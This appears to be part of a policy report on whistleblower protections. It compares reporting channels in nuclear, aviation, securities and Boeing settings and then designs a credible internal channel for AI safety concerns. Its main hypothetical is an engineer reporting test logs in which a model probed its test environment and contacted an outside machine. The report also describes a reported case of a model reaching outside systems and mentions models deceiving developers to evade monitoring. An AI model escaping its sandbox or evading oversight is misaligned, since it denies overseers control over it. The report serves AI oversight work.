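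The researchers thought this cast doubt on the companies' claims that awards would undermine their reporting systems. It does weaken the claim that those systems were worth protecting. But the companies' fear may have been sincere, since employees who can report only to management have the most reason to report outside the company. If so, a company could respond by letting employees report to someone independent of management.

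Very large rewards could still cause harm. The accounting researcher Zheng argues that when rewards are too high, people inside a company share less information, so employees no longer learn enough to report a problem. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes Zheng's conclusion that regulators should set rewards case by case, high enough to encourage reports but not so high that colleagues stop talking to each other.

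### Outcome data and expert opinion

The table groups the features by the type of evidence for them. "Outcome data" means someone measured a result that matters, such as lawsuits or confirmed hazards. "Use" means only that people used the feature.

| Feature | Where tried | Kind of evidence | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-used internal hotline | US public companies | Outcome data: fewer and smaller lawsuits and fines | That the hotline caused the difference; that reporters were safe |
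| Regulator that investigates workers' concerns | Nuclear plants | Outcome data: 18 to 26% of reactor allegations confirmed | That plants became safer as a result |
| Published counts, followed by confidential interviews | Nuclear plants | One clear detection, at Saint Lucie | That the intervention caused the later fall in allegations |
| Outside recipient that removes names | Aviation | Use, plus examples of hazards fixed | The number of accidents prevented |
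| Immunity for honest mistakes | Aviation | Use, but only in combination with confidentiality | Its separate effect |
| Awards for reports to a regulator | Securities | Use, plus penalties that followed from tips | How many reports awards add or divert from internal channels |
| Investigators outside the reporter's management chain | Recommended to Boeing | Expert opinion, based on interviews | That reprisals fall or reports increase |
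| Feedback to reporters | Recommended to Boeing | Expert opinion, based on interviews | The same |

Experts can identify some flaws without a controlled trial, such as the conflict of interest when a manager investigates a complaint from his own department. But a trial could measure how much difference an independent investigator makes and whether employees notice.

Boeing, the FAA and the machinists' union already had a joint agreement on confidential, non-punitive reporting at Boeing's sites in Washington state, and the panel recommended extending such agreements to every site. This gave Boeing an opportunity to test them. It could introduce the agreements at a few randomly chosen sites each year and compare the number of reports, the hazards fixed and the later careers of people who reported with those at sites still waiting.

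## What would make an internal channel credible for AI safety concerns?

Suppose a large AI company in California plans to launch a model in three weeks. An engineer sees in the test logs that the model probed the limits of its test environment and twice got a reply from a machine outside it, though the environment should have no connection to other computers. Her manager blames a network fault. The engineer thinks the model may be able to escape the test environment, and she wants someone to settle the question before the launch. Only five people, including her and her manager, have seen the logs. Nothing in the company's published safety framework forbids the launch, so the company has broken no law.

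She could be wrong. But if the company's channel were credible, she could ask for a review of the logs without risking her career, and a competent person would do it before the launch.

### The report under a typical company policy

AIWI calls OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company, so suppose her employer uses the same rules. OpenAI lists gaps in launch processes among the concerns it wants to hear, so her report qualifies. The policy encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, but her manager has already disagreed with her, so she goes to the Compliance team.

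The report can stall here, because Compliance only has to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. To understand the logs, it will probably consult some of the five people who have seen them, and they may already accept the manager's explanation. Compliance can then close the matter even though nobody has repeated the test.

Compliance also has no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so the launch may happen before the review is finished, and the engineer cannot appeal.

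Suppose she gets a poor performance review two months later and complains of retaliation. The company treats her complaint as a misconduct case, which does have deadlines. But the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and the policy doesn't require that manager to be outside her chain of command. Compliance may also contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes a retaliation or harassment case to see whether anyone has punished them for complaining, but the procedure for safety concerns includes no such check.

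### The report under SB 53

California's SB 53 protects a report about a danger that breaks no law only if a covered employee makes it. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer who happened to read the logs may not. Even a covered employee would need good reason to think that two replies from an outside machine could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an honest engineer might not have that reason.

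She can use the company's anonymous process, but it may be too slow to help before the launch. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the company could send her the first monthly update nine days after the launch and include her report in a quarterly briefing to the directors more than two months after the launch.

The company does not have to tell the state about the logs either. A critical safety incident usually involves harm that has already occurred. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any harm, but not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The engineer can call the Attorney General's hotline, and the Attorney General may pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. But LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company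 has broken no law.

If she is a covered employee and can meet the catastrophic-risk test, SB 53 gives her a good chance of keeping her job, but she is much less likely to get an answer before the launch.

### Nine features and their support

Each feature in the table is meant to prevent a failure seen in the military, the intelligence agencies, Boeing or the AI companies. "Strong" means records from more than one organisation show the problem and some effect of the feature. "Suggestive" means the evidence favours the feature but has other plausible explanations. "Reasoned only" means the failure is real but nobody has published a test of the feature.

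| Feature | Failure behind it | Support | Can a company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that includes lawful but dangerous conduct | An estimated 28% of FBI reprisal complaints closed because the rules did not cover what the employee had reported | Strong | In its policy; protection in court needs law |
| Recipient who answers to independent directors | Boeing managers could investigate reports from their own staff | Suggestive | Yes |
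| Deadlines that send an unanswered report onward | An intelligence employee waited 242 days for a complaint to reach congressional leaders | Suggestive | Yes |
| Outside route that no executive can close | Intelligence chiefs held up complaints to Congress in 2019 and 2025 | Strong for finding hazards, weaker for protecting people | Partly; a regulator's powers need law |
| Advance rules on confidential material | OpenAI and three researchers disagree about what they could tell outsiders | Reasoned only | For evaluators; immunity for reports to regulators needs law |
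| Outside review before a recent reporter's dismissal | Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have checked its case against the three | Reasoned only | Yes |
| Contributing-factor test | About 37% of military cases closed because investigators thought the official would have acted the same way anyway | Suggestive | In private arbitration; courts need law |
| Remedies that restore equity and access | OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk | Reasoned only | Mostly |
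| Published counts with stated denominators | No leading AI company regularly publishes results | Suggestive | Yes |

### Getting an answer before the launch

In the proposed design, the engineer takes the logs to a safety reporting officer. Non-executive directors hire the officer and set the officer's pay, and only they can dismiss the officer. This removes an obvious reason to reject a sound report, which is fear of the company's executives, but independence does not guarantee good decisions. The Labor Department has no ties to the employers it investigates, yet it upheld very few Sarbanes-Oxley complaints.

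OpenAI's directors would suit this role because they have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, this duty is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the company restructure. The directors can apply it to the engineer's concern only if the report reaches them.

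The officer accepts any report of a "substantial and specific danger", the standard that already applies to federal employees. The engineer has to explain how the model might escape and what it might do next, but she does not have to estimate casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe.

Two specialists who did not work on the launch, at least one from outside the company, then repeat the test. They have seven days to give the engineer a written answer. If they miss the deadline, the report automatically goes to the independent directors, and the company cannot launch until those directors decide in writing whether to proceed.

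The channel's time limit has to leave time to act before the launch. The 21 days that the intelligence agencies' urgent-concern procedure allows would use up all of the engineer's three weeks. The channel also needs a way to move a case forward when someone misses a deadline. Military reprisal cases that passed their time limit stalled. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let a worker take a stalled reprisal complaint to court, according to National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

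Some of these reviews will slow companies down, and companies will object to that, but a model's escape can cause a longer delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two months later, Constantin reports, House Democrats asked the company to continue the pause until independent oversight existed.

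Suppose a pause would delay a launch by 60 days and each review delays it by seven. The reviews save time overall if at least one in eight prevents a pause. The proportion may be lower, since many reports will be false alarms. But specialists can often repeat a test while other launch work continues, in which case the review causes no delay.

### Deciding the technical question separately

The company needs different people to decide separately whether the model can escape and whether the engineer's manager punished her for asking. She could suffer reprisal even if she is wrong about the model, and she could deserve her poor performance review even if she is right.

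If one investigator decides both the technical question and the reprisal claim, the answer to the first will tend to influence the second. Suppose the specialists find a faulty network cable. The manager can then present her report as more evidence of bad judgement, although she had good reason to worry when she wrote it. If the model had escaped, the investigator might be too quick to believe that the manager retaliated. The law protects a belief that was reasonable at the time of the report, so whoever decides the reprisal claim should look at the logs as she saw them, without the later test result.

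The two questions also require different evidence and take different amounts of time to answer. Specialists can repeat a test within days, but engineers may dispute a risk for months. A reprisal investigator has to interview witnesses and compare personnel files, and should not have to wait for the engineers to agree.

The federal bill mixes the two by protecting reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the part about the response. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so they overstate what the employee would have to prove, but they are right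 that the wording would draw a court into the technical dispute. In the engineer's case, the company could argue that her manager had responded by checking the network settings.

### When only five people know

An anonymous hotline would do little to hide the engineer. Her manager knows he didn't write the report, which leaves four people who could have. If two of them have said they agree with him, that leaves two. OpenAI says it cannot use its hotline's metadata to identify anyone, but a manager doesn't need metadata if the report describes a log that few people have read.

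OpenAI's policy does not restrict who can use its anonymous line, and AIWI commends that. Opening the line to more staff makes a vague report harder to trace, but only five people have seen these logs, so a report that describes them would still be easier to trace.

The officer can protect her better by hiding the fact that anyone reported. For example, the officer could have specialists recheck the test environments of several models, including this one, as a routine audit. That works only if the company runs such audits regularly, since a first audit three weeks before a launch would give her away. The company should also forbid managers from trying to identify a reporter. OpenAI promises staff in the European Union that it will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without consent, unless the law requires it. It could extend that promise to everyone.

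Anonymity can also weaken a later reprisal claim, because the employee would have to show that her manager knew or suspected she had made the report. The officer who receives the report should therefore give her a dated receipt and keep a sealed copy. This would let her stay anonymous for as long as that helps her and still be able to prove later what she wrote and when.

### Taking the evidence outside

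Suppose the directors side with the manager, but the engineer still thinks the launch is dangerous. She needs someone outside the company who can examine the logs. Nuclear plant workers can take their concerns to their regulator, which has been better at confirming hazards than reprisals.

An executive can block an outside reporting channel without forbidding anyone to use it. Tulsi Gabbard's office held up a complaint to Congress by not supplying directions for sending it securely. An AI company should therefore choose an outside recipient, sign a contract with them and set up a secure way to send files before anyone has something to report. Only the independent directors should be able to end the contract.

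Reports could go to an outside evaluator such as METR, but a company can limit what an evaluator sees. In a September letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the outside audit. According to the letter, OpenAI gave the auditors data on only one week of the agents' operation and limited their other access. OpenAI may have had security reasons for this, but an evaluator who sees only what the company selects cannot check a report about anything else. Evaluators should be able to send the independent directors a list of the requests that executives refused.

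The strongest objection to outside routes is that dangerous information could leak. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and a public disclosure might help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. It suggests protecting reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely.

An outside specialist could judge the engineer's concern from the logs, the network settings and a description of the test, so she would not need to send the model's weights or explain how the company trained it. The company could list in advance which materials employees may give to which recipients, and how. For anything not on the list, the engineer would ask the officer, who would have two days to answer and would tell the directors about any refusal.

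OpenAI has published information about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. Employees need matching rules on what they can tell those testers. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say the company was still writing its policies while they worked with METR. Clear rules would have made it much easier to tell whether a deliberate leak had occurred, though they would not have prevented one.

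An AI company could also retaliate against an evaluator's staff, even though it does not employ them, if, for example, a METR researcher found that the company had misreported test results. Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

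The proposal would also protect some disclosures to the public, which SB 53 does not. An employee could go public if earlier reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if using the channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. These conditions are sensible, but the proposal excludes only classified information. A method for getting a model out of its test environment is probably not classified, and publishing it could help others do the same. A better rule would protect an engineer who warned the public that the model might escape, but not if she published the method.

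### Reviewing a dismissal before it takes effect

Suppose the company now decides to dismiss the engineer for copying the logs to her own laptop. She says she was preserving evidence. Under the proposed design, an outside employment lawyer chosen by the independent directors reviews the decision before it takes effect. The lawyer finds out when the company first objected to the copying and how it treated other employees who had copied files for reasons unrelated to safety. The review can take up to ten working days. The engineer stays on full pay during that time, but the company can cut off her access to its systems immediately if it fears theft.

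Nobody has published a test of such a review. The main argument for it is that investigators work faster and get better evidence before a dispute becomes a lawsuit. A reviewer with both sides' records could have answered within days some questions about OpenAI's October dismissals that were still open in December.

Some employees who expect to lose their jobs would file a safety report to get this protection. The Army's inspector general complained in 2018 that soldiers used reprisal complaints in this way. Here, the tactic would gain an employee about two weeks' pay. If the manager had given written warnings before the report, the reviewer could approve the dismissal quickly. California's SB 53 addresses the same problem by specifying that a temporary court order does not stop a company from dismissing an employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

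The company also has to decide how long the protection lasts. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the law should presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer shows otherwise. They take the rule from SB 497, a different California law, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The presumption would help an employee who has little evidence beyond the timing. But a manager could wait until day 91, and many employees have only one or two performance reviews a year, so the next review may come after the 90 days end. The outside review should apply for a year after a report, even if the law adopts a 90-day presumption.

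After that, the engineer would rely on the contributing-factor test, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone. It could use its records of similar cases to do so. Placing that burden on the employer makes sense because it holds those records, but the evidence for the test is only suggestive, since the Defense Department's figures show no clear rise in upheld complaints under it.

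### Restoring equity and access

If the engineer wins, recovering her salary may make up for only part of her loss. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity and the rest, roughly $240,000 to $312,000, in cash. The federal bill would award double back pay, so if a court counted only cash, she would get $480,000 to $624,000 for a year out of work, about the same as her usual cash and equity combined.

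Doubling the cash would therefore roughly cover one year's pay, but it would not make up for older unvested grants or a rise in the share price. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy could cover as little as 20 to 30% of the real loss. For that to happen, the losses from unvested grants or a higher share price would have to be large, which is plausible at a fast-growing company. The law is also uncertain, because a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the federal bills that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

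Without waiting for Congress, a company can promise that employees will keep their vested equity whatever they say, and that unvested equity will keep vesting while a reprisal claim is open. The promise matters most to people who are close to a vesting date. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another employee might have kept quiet for those two months rather than give up the equity.

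The engineer should also get back her access to the model, her computing power and her place on the project. Without them, she could not do her old work even if she had her title back, much as an intelligence officer who loses a clearance can keep a job in name only.

For an employee on a work visa, dismissal can also end the right to live in the United States. Gitau and colleagues propose that employees facing this kind of retaliation get work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is open. Only Congress can provide that, but a company can promise not to withdraw its sponsorship during a review.

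### Publishing the results

Each year, the company should publish how many safety reports it received, how many it closed without a technical review, how long the answers took and how many decisions changed as a result. For reprisal claims, it should publish the number of complaints, full investigations, settlements and upheld cases, so readers can calculate rates per complaint and per investigation.

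The company should also count how many people who reported a concern left within a year, and compare their departure rate with that of similar colleagues who reported nothing. This would pick up employees who were pushed out but never filed a reprisal complaint. The comparison would be hard to interpret at first because the numbers would be small. If six of 30 people who reported concerns left when the usual rate would predict three, the difference could easily be chance, so the company would need several years of data.

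Publishing detailed figures could expose someone like the engineer, whose case might be the only one that delayed a launch that year. The company could combine several years in its public totals and let an outside auditor check the individual files. The evidence for publishing counts is only suggestive. An unusual number of allegations led nuclear inspectors to a real problem at the Saint Lucie plant, but the inspectors needed confidential interviews to find out what it was.

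### What a company can do alone, and what needs a law

A company could adopt most of the nine features without new legislation, but it could also drop them once a report became inconvenient. It can make dropping them harder by writing the protections into employment contracts and stating that the rules in force on the day of a report will govern that report. Courts could then enforce the protections, whereas AIWI doubts they could enforce an ordinary policy. State officials can also demand binding commitments when a company needs their approval, as the two attorneys general did with OpenAI.

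A company cannot provide every protection. It cannot give the engineer immunity from trade secret law if she later joins a competitor and reports her old employer to a regulator. It also cannot give a regulator authority to stop a lawful but dangerous launch, or change the burden of proof in court. Of these, the federal bill would change only the burden of proof.

Larger penalties also require a law. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be $5 million, which is 500 times California's maximum fine for retaliation.

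Smaller AI companies may find parts of this design too expensive. A company with 30 employees has little need for a full-time reporting officer, and its staff would probably guess who had made a report. Several small companies could instead share the cost of one outside recipient. Each still needs access to one, because a small company can train a dangerous model. Rules on confidential material cost little to write, and a company pays for a review before dismissal only when it wants to dismiss someone who has recently reported.
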